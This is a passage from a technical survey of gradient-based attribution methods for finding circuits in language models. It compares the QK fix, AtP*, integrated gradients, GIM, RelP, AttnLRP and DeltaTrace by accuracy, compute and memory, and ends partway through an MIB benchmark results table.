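where $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on token $j$ at point $t$ of the path. The bracket compares what the signal adds to token $s$ with what it adds to the other tokens on average. A signal that raises every score equally gets zero, as it should, because the softmax ignores such a change.

Completeness does hold here for internal components, because the contributions add up exactly and all move in a straight line. The signals' scores sum to the actual attention weight minus $1/d$, the uniform weight over $d$ tokens. Computing the integral requires only repeated softmaxes, so Franco and colleagues can use 64 steps with one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

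ACC++ then removes the highest-scoring signals one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version used a linear substitute for the softmax and matched signals to components less precisely. The circuits from ACC++ are two to ten times smaller than those from the earlier version. On name completion in Gemma-2 2B, for example, the average number of components fell from 688 to 87.

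These scores measure contributions to an attention weight, not to the model's output, so they can't replace $I(n)$. But the same integral could extend the QK fix to upstream nodes. If the path ran from the clean attention scores to the patched ones, the contributions would add up to the exact change in each attention weight. Multiplying them by the slopes $g_j$ would then divide a key's corrected effect among the components that produced the key. Franco and colleagues don't test this variant.

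## What each method costs

Integrated gradients can correct for more kinds of nonlinearity than the QK fix, but it requires running the model several more times. We can compare all the methods by counting forward passes per prompt pair, using Nanda's assumption that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

### Scoring nodes

For a model with 32 layers, the totals are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in forward passes |
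|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| QK fix | 2, plus under 2 for attention | 1 | under 6 |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients on embeddings, five steps | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| AtP\*, reusing intermediate results | 2, plus under 2 for attention | 17.5 | about 39 |
| AtP\* | 2, plus under 2 for attention | 33 | about 70 |
| Integrated gradients on each layer's activations, five steps | 162 | 160 | about 480 |

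GradDrop accounts for most of the cost of AtP\*, because it adds a backward pass for every layer. Kramár and colleagues point out that reusing intermediate results cuts the number of extra passes from $L$ to $(L+1)/2$, or 16.5 here. Dropping layer 20, for example, doesn't change the gradient at any later layer, so the code can copy that part from the ordinary backward pass and recompute only the earlier layers. (The 16.5 already has room for the ordinary pass, so a careful implementation could bring the total down to about 37.)

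Counting a forward pass as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2, each step of integrated gradients on the embeddings takes 3 units. Five steps take 15, and the clean and corrupted runs add 2, for a total of 17. The last step uses the clean prompt, so code that reuses the clean run can save one forward pass.

Interpolating activations takes far more compute because the method works through the layers one at a time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that the number of passes generally grows with the number of steps for the embedding version, and with steps times layers for the activation version. The figure of 480 assumes one sweep per layer. Treating attention and MLP blocks separately, as in the version that Hanna and colleagues describe, doubles it to about 960. Restarting each pass at the layer being interpolated would roughly halve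 the compute, since nothing before that layer changes.

The QK fix therefore takes about a third as much compute as five-step integrated gradients on the embeddings. Full AtP\* takes about four times as much as integrated gradients, or just over twice as much with reuse, but these ratios depend on the model's depth. AtP\* takes about 30 passes (19 with reuse) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and about 166 (87 with reuse) in an 80-layer model. Five-step integrated gradients takes 17 in both.

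The assumption that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes comes from training, where the backward pass computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations. Attribution needs only the activation gradients. If the code switches off the weight gradients, the compute for a backward pass is closer to that of one forward pass. The totals then fall to the equivalent of under 5 forward passes for the QK fix, 12 for five-step integrated gradients and about 37 for full AtP\*, which leaves the methods in the same order.

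EAP-GP, whose integration path depends on the model, takes roughly twice as much computation as EAP-IG at the same number of steps, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The timings in the original EAP-GP paper showed a fivefold difference. The 200 steps that Wu and colleagues used for CEAP come to about 600 forward passes. GIM changes the backward pass instead of repeating it, so it stays close to the 4 passes of the plain method. Its only extra work, according to Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, is storing the normalisation factors and recomputing the softmax during the backward pass.

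### Scoring edges

Edge attribution patching runs the same passes, then scores every pair of upstream and downstream nodes. Each score is the dot product of the change that the upstream node makes to the residual stream and the gradient at the downstream node's input. We compute each of these vectors once per node, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, and each pair needs $d_{\text{resid}}$ multiplications per token, where $d_{\text{resid}}$ is the width of the residual stream.

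Kramár and colleagues calculate that this step takes more compute than producing the vectors, even in Pythia-2.8B with a single node per MLP layer. Their general formula counts every pair of nodes in different layers, but their more detailed formulas leave out pairs that can't be edges (a query can't feed directly into another query). A model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and $d_{\text{resid}}$ = 4,096 has about seven billion parameters. If its nodes are heads and whole MLP layers, the pairs need 6.5 billion multiplications per token, or about one extra forward pass. If every MLP neuron is a node, they need as much compute as roughly 40 forward passes.

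The QK fix makes edges into queries and keys much more expensive. Plain edge scoring uses one gradient vector per downstream key, but the exact correction needs the change in that key's score for every query that reads it. There are two ways to get these changes:

- Convert the clean queries into residual-stream vectors once, then take the dot product of the upstream change with each of them. A key has $(T+1)/2$ queries to compare with on average, so this multiplies the cost by $(T+1)/2$.
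- Convert the upstream change into a key vector of length $d_{\text{key}}$, then compare it with the ordinary queries. The conversion is expensive but each comparison is then short, and the cost rises by a factor of $d_{\text{key}}\big(1 + \frac{T+1}{2d_{\text{resid}}}\big)$.

Edges into queries work the same way with the roles of queries and keys exchanged. Using whichever route is cheaper gives an overhead of

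$$\min\left(\frac{T+1}{2},\; d_{\text{key}}\Big(1 + \frac{T+1}{2d_{\text{resid}}}\Big)\right)$$

With $d_{\text{resid}}$ = 4,096 and $d_{\text{key}}$ = 128, the first route takes less compute up to about 263 tokens. The factor is 10.5 at 20 tokens and about 144 at 1,024 tokens.

EAP-IG avoids any such multiplier. Let $\Delta_u$ be the upstream node's change and $g_v^k$ the gradient at the downstream node on step $k$. The change is the same at every step, so

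$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_u^\top g_v^k = \Delta_u^\top\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v^k\right)$$

We can average the gradients first and then combine the pairs once. Combining them at every step gives the same scores but runs the compute-heavy part five times. The QK fix has no equivalent shortcut because the softmax responds differently to each upstream change. CEAP can't average first either, because it multiplies each gradient by the movement in its own step.

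For the seven-billion-parameter model, with heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, this reverses the order of the methods on long prompts:

| Prompt length | Plain EAP | EAP with the QK fix | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | about 5 | about 11 | about 18 |
| 1,024 tokens | about 5 | about 93 | about 18 |

The crossover is at a prompt length of around 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues also recommend recomputing the MLP's nonlinear function for edges. With whole MLP layers as nodes, this adds nearly ten forward passes at any prompt length, so their edge method takes slightly more compute than EAP-IG even at 20 tokens.

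GradDrop would add still more computation. It takes absolute values before averaging, so it can't merge the gradients from different dropped layers first. At 1,024 tokens, combining it with the QK fix raises the overhead on query and key edges from 144 to about 392.

### Memory

The QK fix needs every attention weight and its gradient, and the number of weights grows with the square of the prompt length. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a 1,024-token prompt produces about 1.07 billion attention weights. In a 16-bit format, the weights take 2.1 GB of memory and their gradients take another 2.1 GB. The weights and gradients each take less than 1 MB at 20 tokens and 137 GB at 8,192 tokens.

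Fused attention kernels, the fast routines most current models use, avoid this memory use by computing the softmax in small blocks, so a researcher's code has no attention weights or gradients to save. On short prompts, the simplest solution is to switch the model to a plain attention implementation, usually called "eager". On longer prompts, rebuilding the weights and slopes from the saved vectors, one layer at a time, works better. At 1,024 tokens, one layer's weights take only 67 MB. The queries and keys from both runs add about 1.1 GB across the whole model, but this grows in proportion to the prompt length, not its square.

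Integrated gradients works with unmodified fused kernels because it needs gradients only on the nodes. It can process one blend at a time and keep a running sum, so extra steps take more time but no more memory.

GradDrop can also keep a running sum, but it has to store the clean run's activations until the last backward pass. Saving all 32 estimates for each node is practical for attention heads but not for neurons. A model of this size has 537 million neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, and saving all their estimates would take 34 GB.

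Neuron edges take more computation to score. Kramár and colleagues speed this up by multiplying the weight matrices together in advance, but for 32 layers the products take 31 times as much space as the MLP weights. They suggest keeping only the largest scores.

### Verification

Verifying a node takes one forward pass per prompt pair, so we can compare the extra compute a better estimate needs with the verification it saves. The QK fix makes up for its extra compute if it moves the lowest-ranked node we want up by two places. Five-step integrated gradients on the embeddings must move it up by 13 places, AtP\* with reuse by 35, and full AtP\* by 66. These numbers matter mainly to someone who plans to verify only 20 or 30 nodes.

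Measuring a circuit's faithfulness can take longer than finding the circuit. It was the slowest step when Hanna and colleagues moved from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and they cut the test to 100 examples per task. The time required grows with the number of nodes in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues multiply the work further by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes for every method.

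Real patching of every edge is possible only in small models. Even GPT-2 small needs 32,491 forward passes per prompt pair, one for each edge. Of the language models in their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues ran this method only on GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. They used fewer examples than for the other methods, so its scores there are a less reliable reference than readers might expect from a method called "exact".

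### Public code

Code for EAP-IG is easier to find and better tested than code for AtP\*. Hanna and colleagues released an implementation with their experiments, and EAP-IG is the recommended default in CircuitKIT, the library that Seth and colleagues describe. Six of CircuitKIT's thirteen discovery algorithms, including EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, are in its stable tier, tested on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

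One of the other seven algorithms, "atp-gd", is probably attribution patching with GradDrop, judging by its name. Algorithms in its tier have been validated only on GPT-2 and the name-completion task. No algorithm on the list is named for the QK fix, and CircuitKIT scores attention at each head's output, which comes after the softmax, so the fix would have nothing to correct. Anyone comparing neuron results should also check the `post_act` option. By default, an MLP "neuron" in CircuitKIT is one dimension of the MLP's output to the residual stream, whereas `post_act` selects the hidden units that Kramár and colleagues call neurons.

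koayon's *atp_star* is the PyTorch version of the method that Kramár and colleagues proposed. Its progress list covers plain attribution patching, the QK fix, GradDrop, the fast key algorithm, verification, the diagnostic for missed nodes and support for models other than GPT-2. The project has no packaged release, so users would need to check that the code includes the parts they need.

Edin and colleagues provide a Python package for GIM, `gim-explain`, which runs on Hugging Face models and has optional support for TransformerLens. Its basic command scores input tokens. To score edges, a researcher runs ordinary edge attribution patching with GIM's backward pass instead of the standard one.

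## Changing how gradients pass through attention

The QK fix corrects the scores of queries and keys but doesn't change the backward pass, so a neuron that helps build a saturated key still gets far too little credit. Several other methods change the backward pass at every attention layer, which also changes the scores of all earlier nodes. These methods define a correct score differently, and some are designed to measure something other than $I(n)$.

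### Two keys that do the same job

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) addresses a weakness in patching one node at a time. Suppose a query gives three tokens attention weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the tokens' values are [1, 1, 0], so the head's output is 1. If we remove the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The same happens if we remove only the second score. The output changes only if we remove both, because the weight then goes to the third token, whose value is 0. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair.

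The gradient is zero here as well. As before, the slope for a token's score is $p_t\,(g_t - b)$, where $g_t$ is the slope for its attention weight and $b$ is the average of these slopes, weighted by attention. If every token with a noticeable weight has the same slope $c$, then $b$ is also about $c$ because the weights sum to 1, so $g_t - b$ is about zero for those tokens. In the example, $g_t$ and $b$ are both 1.

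This problem differs from saturation because neither of the first two weights is near 0 or 1, and removing a score moves half of the attention. The QK fix calculates that movement exactly, then multiplies it by the difference in slope between the two tokens. That difference is zero, so activation patching, plain attribution patching and the QK fix all give each score an attribution of zero.

The QK fix gives redundant keys no credit because it includes the softmax's normalisation. Edin and colleagues describe the fix as ignoring the normalisation, but if it did, its estimate here would be −0.5, because the first token would lose 0.5 of attention weight and no other token would gain any.

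### GIM's three changes

GIM runs the model as usual but recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature for the backward pass. This means dividing every score by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, which makes the weights more even. Edin and colleagues use $T = 2$, which they chose from results for Gemma-2 2B on two datasets. *Matryoshka attribution*, which sets out the rules of several such methods side by side, gives a version in which the slope becomes

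$$\frac{1}{T}\; p^{(T)}_t\,\big(g_t - b^{(T)}\big)$$

where $p^{(T)}$ are the softened weights and $b^{(T)}$ is the average slope under them.

Raising the temperature doesn't help if the third weight is exactly zero, since it stays zero. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the ordinary slope for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. At $T = 2$, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the slope roughly triples to 0.0155 because the third token's larger weight moves the average value further from 1. If all three tokens had the same value, no temperature would help.

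A higher temperature also reduces the saturation problem, including for upstream nodes. For the key with log-odds of 5 and only one other token to attend to, setting $T = 2$ halves the log-odds to 2.5 and raises the slope from 0.0066 to 0.035. A patch that lowers the score by 10 then gets an estimate of −0.35 instead of −0.066, whether the patched node is the key or an earlier neuron. The true effect is −0.987. But one fixed temperature can't suit every key and patch. At $T = 2$, a patch that lowers the same key's score by only 1 gets an estimate of −0.035, three times its true effect of −0.011. For a key with log-odds of 20 and a shift of −40, the estimate is only about −0.001, although the true effect is nearly −1.

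GIM's second change is to treat the normalisation scaling factor as a constant during the backward pass. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer. If a patch removes part of the stream, this rescaling enlarges what is left and partly compensates for the removal. Holding the factor constant leaves this compensation out of the gradient.

The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. GIM does this for attention weights and values, for queries and keys, and for the two branches of a gated MLP (a common MLP block that multiplies two intermediate results). Suppose a product is 3 × 4, and both factors fall to zero. The product falls by 12, but the gradient attributes the full 12 to each factor, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient attributes 6 to each factor, which adds up to the correct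 12.

However, halving makes the estimate wrong for a single patch. Setting only one of the two factors to zero lowers the product by 12, but GIM would estimate 6. A key's score passes through two of these products within its own head, so GIM divides it by four, whereas it divides a value's score by two. If a node acts through the values of three successive attention layers, GIM divides its estimate by eight. The rule therefore changes both the size of the scores and how different kinds of node rank against one another.

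Edin and colleagues found that the three changes improved their results much more together than separately. They can't say whether the higher temperature helps by correcting self-repair, because it alters the gradient in other ways too. The higher temperature sometimes made results worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. That model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models', but Edin and colleagues couldn't establish that this was the cause.

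### Redundancy in real models

To check that attention self-repair occurs in practice, Edin and colleagues selected queries that draw on several tokens, meaning that more than one token's weight times its slope exceeded a threshold. For each query, they removed the two largest attention scores, first separately and then together. They measured the change in $\sum_k p_k g_k$, a first-order estimate of the head's contribution, so that compensation by later components wouldn't affect the result.

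In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, removing both scores consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The reported results for other models and datasets are similar. GIM's softened softmax also gave the most redundant scores larger slopes than the ordinary gradient did.

The selection nearly guarantees the first result. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.4 and a slope of 1, and the remaining 0.2 goes to tokens with a slope of zero, removing either score lowers the sum by 0.13, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. The joint effect is larger for any pair of weights in this arrangement. So the test shows that some queries attend to several useful tokens, but it doesn't measure what share of a model's heads behave this way. Because the slopes stay fixed, it also doesn't measure how much the model's output would change.

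### Whether redundant causes deserve credit

Edin and colleagues defend giving credit to redundant scores with an example from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so he would have died even if one soldier had not fired, yet both soldiers are responsible. By the same reasoning, two keys that both direct attention to useful values deserve credit even if the model would still perform well with either one removed.

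They don't extend this credit to backup heads that are inactive on the clean prompt and start working only after a patch, because those heads didn't contribute to the original output. Similarly, cancer didn't help to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, even if he would have died of it later had he survived the shooting in Sarajevo.

This is a convincing account of responsibility, but Kramár and colleagues define a node's contribution as the effect of patching it alone. By that definition, a redundant key has a contribution near zero, and a high score for it is a false positive. If a researcher checks GIM's ranking with single patches, the redundant keys that GIM was designed to find will show almost no effect. To confirm them, the researcher has to patch them together, but GIM's scores don't show which keys form a pair.

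Starting from the corrupted run can also reveal redundant keys, without changing the gradient. Suppose the weights are again 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the corrupted prompt lowers the scores of both useful keys by 8. Patching one corrupted key into the clean run changes the output by only −0.010, while patching both changes it by −0.958. But restoring one clean key in the corrupted run raises the output by 0.948. Activation patching in this direction therefore gives both keys nearly full credit, as does the QK fix if we calculate it from the corrupted run. However, restoring one node at a time misses nodes that work only in combination. Running both directions covers both cases and takes about two extra passes, although AtP\* ranked nodes less accurately from the corrupted run in the Pythia tests.

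### Rules from relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older family of attribution methods that work backwards through the model, dividing its output among the components of each layer under rules designed to keep the total constant. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient computed by applying these rules in a modified backward pass. The score is still the activation difference times the coefficient.

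AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a related set of rules for transformers. The rules differ from GIM's mainly in how they treat attention:

| Step in the model | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights times values | Weights constant | Gradient halved | Gradient halved |
| Softmax | No gradient | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at $T = 2$ |
| Queries times keys | No gradient | Gradient halved | Gradient halved |
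| Product in a gated MLP | Gradient halved | Gradient halved | Gradient halved |
| Scaling factor in normalisation | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| GELU and similar functions | Treated as a fixed multiple of the input | Treated as a fixed multiple of the input | Ordinary gradient |

RelP holds the attention weights constant because an attention head's output depends on the input in two ways, through the values and through the weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explain that these dependencies can be correlated, which can stop the total from staying constant. With the weights held constant, no gradient reaches the queries and keys, so each of them scores exactly zero. The saturated key with a true effect of −0.987 gets 0, which is worse than the plain method's −0.066. An earlier neuron's score includes its effect on the values a head copies but omits its effect on the head's attention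 weights.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, where the zero scores for queries and keys don't show up directly. RelP's scores matched the results of real patching better than plain attribution patching's did, most clearly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. This improvement can't come from a better estimate of the softmax's slope, because RelP doesn't estimate that slope. RelP suits these coarser nodes but can't find important queries and keys.

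AttnLRP sends the ordinary gradient through the softmax, so the slope for the saturated key is as small as before. The two halvings then divide the estimate by four, to −0.017. *Matryoshka attribution* also tries a version of RelP that restores the ordinary gradient to queries and keys. This version no longer keeps the total constant, and saturation affects it as much as it affects plain attribution patching.

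Even when LRP's rules keep the total constant, RelP's scores need not add up to the change in the metric between the two prompts. LRP's total is the sum of each activation times its coefficient, but RelP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the activations on the two prompts.

### A softmax rule that shares out the total

*Matryoshka attribution* tests another rule for the softmax, under the name RelP+Shapley. It replaces the ordinary slope for a token's score with

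$$\frac{p_t}{s_t}\, b$$

If we multiply this by the score $s_t$, the token's share is $p_t b$. The shares add up to $b$, the total credit that the attention weights received, so the softmax step conserves credit. With weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values of [1, 1, 0], each of the first two scores gets 0.5, so the rule handles redundant keys as Edin and colleagues would want.

It does so by leaving out each token's individual contribution, since $g_t$ appears only inside the average. If the values were [1, 0, 0], the first two scores would each get 0.25, even though the second token adds nothing to the output.

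Dividing by the score is a more basic flaw. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged but changes this rule's estimate. For the saturated key with one other token, scores of 5 and 0 give an estimate of −1.97 for a shift of −10, before any halving. Scores of 10 and 5 give −0.99, although the attention weights and the true effect are the same. A negative score reverses the estimate's sign. These problems may help explain why the rule found much less faithful circuits than AttnLRP did in the paper's tests.

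### Slopes from two runs

All the rules so far use activations from one run, but *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from two. It aims to show how much each word in a prompt raises or lowers the probability of a given response. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each word under study, and scores the same response both times.

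For each function in the model, they then replace the gradient with the slope of the straight line between its values in the two runs:

$$\frac{f(a_1) - f(a_0)}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Multiplying this slope by the change in the input gives the exact change in the output, however curved the function is. One backward pass combines the slopes from all the layers.

When both factors of a product change, DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor over the two runs. For example, if the factors fall from 3 and 4 to 2 and 3, the product falls from 12 to 6. The contributions are −1 × 3.5 and −1 × 2.5, which sum to −6, the exact change. The ordinary gradient gives −7, and the halved gradient gives −3.5. If both factors fall to zero, each average is half the original value, so the halving rule is a special case of DeltaTrace's rule.

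The softmax takes a little more work because every weight depends on every score. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs. The log of each attention weight is its score minus a quantity $a$ that is the same for every token, so $\Delta \log p_i = \Delta s_i - \Delta a$. Now define

$$\ell_i = \frac{\Delta p_i}{\Delta \log p_i}$$

(or simply $p_i$ if the weight doesn't change). This gives $\Delta p_i = \ell_i(\Delta s_i - \Delta a)$. The changes in the weights must sum to zero, which means that $\Delta a$ is the average of the score changes, weighted by $\ell$. The slope for a token's score is then

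$$\ell_t\,(m_t - \bar{m}), \qquad \bar{m} = \frac{\sum_j \ell_j\, m_j}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

where $m_t$ is the slope that reaches the token's attention weight from the later layers. This is the ordinary gradient with $\ell$ in place of the weights from a single run.

For the saturated key with one other token, each weight changes by 0.987 and its log changes by 5, so both values of $\ell$ are 0.197. The average slope is 0.5, and the slope for the key's score is 0.197 × 0.5, or 0.0987. Multiplying by −10 gives −0.987, the true effect. The result is also exact when the log-odds go from 20 to −20, where integrated gradients needed many steps.

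The words' contributions add up to the measured change in the response's log probability. But, as with EAP-IG, the slopes describe the effect of changing everything together, not of patching one node alone. Liang and colleagues tested the method only on input words. The backward pass also produces a slope for every internal activation, so researchers could use it to score nodes, but there is no evidence yet of how well that works.

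### Splitting an attention score into features

One can also explain an attention score directly, without sending a gradient through the softmax, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic do in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They describe the residual stream as a sum of features, which are directions that a separately trained network picks out and that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "first name".

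The query and the key are each a linear function of the residual stream at their own position. If the stream is $\sum_a x_a$ at the query's position and $\sum_b y_b$ at the key's, the score is

$$s = \sum_a \sum_b x_a^\top W\, y_b$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score once we include a bias and whatever the features fail to capture.

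Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, held attention patterns constant, as RelP does. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku copied "Sally" from earlier in the prompt, but not why it attended there. The pair scores show that the relevant heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

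They had to change about 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads were compensating. This is another kind of self-repair, which the softened softmax doesn't address.

The pair scores explain an attention score, but the head uses an attention weight, which also depends on every other token's score. Suppose a pair of features adds 3 to the score of a token with log-odds of 8. Removing the pair leaves log-odds of 5 and lowers the weight only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition between positions. The method can show which pairs of features raise a head's attention scores, but a large pair score doesn't mean that patching either feature would change the output.

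### What each score measures

The saturated key and the redundant pair show how much these methods differ. In both cases below, only the keys differ between the two prompts, and the metric is the head's output. The saturated key's score falls by 10, and the head has one other token to attend to. In the redundant pair, both keys' scores fall by 8, and the last column gives the estimate for one of them.

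| Method | Saturated key | One of two redundant keys |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of patching that key alone | −0.987 | −0.010 |
| Plain attribution patching | −0.066 | −0.040 |
| QK fix | −0.987 | −0.010 |
| RelP | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | −0.017 | −0.010 |
| GIM | −0.088 | −0.031 |
| DeltaTrace's rules | −0.987 | −0.479 |

The QK fix measures the effect of patching one key and is correct in both cases. DeltaTrace splits the effect of changing everything (−0.958 for the redundant pair) equally between the two keys. Integrated gradients would give the same answers as DeltaTrace here with enough steps, if the scores moved evenly along the path. AttnLRP's −0.010 for the redundant key is a coincidence, since it is the plain estimate divided by four.

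GIM's scores are the hardest to interpret because they don't correspond to any particular intervention and depend on a temperature that Edin and colleagues chose by experiment. The halving also obscures much of the higher temperature's effect. GIM's estimate for the redundant key is smaller than the plain one, but value scores are halved too, so the key's score still rises relative to theirs. GIM's scores are therefore useful for ranking nodes, but not for estimating how much a patch would change the output.

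These differences affect which components researchers find. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran RelP and EAP-IG on six tasks in five models, scoring attention heads and whole MLP blocks. On the same example, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Changing the method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

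Frozen attention can't explain all of this disagreement, because RelP also treats normalisation and MLP blocks differently. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. Anyone comparing circuits from different papers should first check that the same method produced them.

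## Accuracy of the attention corrections against integrated gradients

Several experiments test an attention correction and integrated gradients (IG) on the same task, but differ in how they measure accuracy. Some compare the attribution scores with real patching effects. Others remove whole sets of components and measure how the output changes, which is closer to what GIM estimates than to what the QK fix estimates. Only one experiment includes the QK fix.

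### The QK fix, GIM and IG layer by layer

In the first version of the GIM paper, Edin and colleagues compared plain attribution patching, IG, GIM and the softmax part of AtP\*, leaving out GradDrop. They used Llama-3.2 1B and 3B and Gemma-2 2B, with datasets for answering questions, checking facts, and detecting sentiment and hate speech. At each layer, they scored the hidden representation and then replaced pieces of it with the layer's average, in order of score. They summarised the results with two measures:

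- Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output when the highest-scoring pieces go first. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the average fall when the lowest-scoring pieces go first. Lower is better.

GIM did best in the earliest layers, while IG was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. An early activation passes through more attention, normalisation and MLP steps before the output, so GIM's changes to the backward pass have more effect in early layers. Some IG curves were unfinished because computing IG for every layer took several days per dataset for the two larger models.

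The plots include a curve for the softmax correction, but the text never describes it. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AtP\*. The QK fix corrects the scores of queries and keys, not of the hidden representation that feeds into them, so applying it here requires extending the method. Edin and colleagues' description of the fix also differs from Kramár and colleagues' formula, so they may have tested something else.

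Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that GradDrop and IG performed almost equally well on Gemma-2 9B, but they tested only MLP neurons, where the QK fix has nothing to correct. It is therefore still unknown how the fix compares with IG on saturated queries and keys in a real model.

### How much of GIM's lead comes from the softmax

GIM also changes how gradients pass through normalisation and products, so a lead over IG needn't have anything to do with attention. Edin and colleagues separated the three changes in a test on input tokens, in which they replaced each token's embedding with that of a whitespace token. Setting the temperature to 1 restores the ordinary softmax gradient and keeps the other two changes. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over the six datasets:

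| Model | IG | AttnLRP | GIM, temperature 1 | GIM, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.55 | not tested | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

GIM clearly beats IG in four of the five models, and it keeps most of that lead without the higher temperature. AttnLRP, which also uses the ordinary softmax gradient, does about as well. GIM's other two changes matter much more. In Gemma-2 2B, its average falls from 0.56 to 0.44 if the normalisation factor is not held constant, and to 0.21 without the halving rule.

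The higher temperature looks more useful on sufficiency, where it improved the average in four of the five models. The largest improvement was in Qwen-2.5 3B, where the average fell from 0.53 to 0.40, compared with 0.60 for IG. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the higher temperature made both measures worse.

IG's score of 0.07 in that model is suspiciously low. Edin and colleagues describe the gradients in Qwen models as generally very large, so the integral may have needed more steps. Overall, the table supports the claim that GIM's combination of rules works on tokens more strongly than the claim that correcting the softmax beats integrating along a path.

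### How MIB scores a circuit

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, allows a broader comparison. In its circuit track, a method scores every edge in a model. The benchmark code then builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. The metric $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt. For a circuit $\mathcal{C}$, a full model $\mathcal{N}$ and an empty circuit $\varnothing$, faithfulness is

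$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes, so they define a separate score for each. If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

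The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits perform the task better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components favouring the wrong answer can outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits depart from the full model in either direction, and 0 is best. CPR uses circuits made of the edges with the highest signed scores, while CMD uses circuits made of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

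Both scores depend mainly on large circuits. MIB approximates the integrals with trapezoids between the ten sizes, and the gap between 20% and 50% of the edges is far wider than the gap between 0.1% and 0.2%. Excluding the full model, whose faithfulness is always 1, the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges account for about 80% of the weight, and all the circuits with 1% or fewer account for about 2%. A researcher who wants a short list of important edges should therefore look at the faithfulness of the small circuits separately.

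This weighting also explains the CPR of roughly 0.25 that Mueller and colleagues report for a random ranking. Random circuits barely work until they include every edge, but the last trapezoid alone contributes 0.25.

### IG and GIM on MIB

The benchmark covers name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenge version. Mueller and colleagues tested plain EAP and both forms of EAP-IG, with five integration steps, on 11 combinations of task and model. In the later version of their paper, Edin and colleagues added GIM by running EAP with GIM's backward pass. The table shows CPR on the public test set:

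| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG-activations | EAP-IG-inputs | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.82 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
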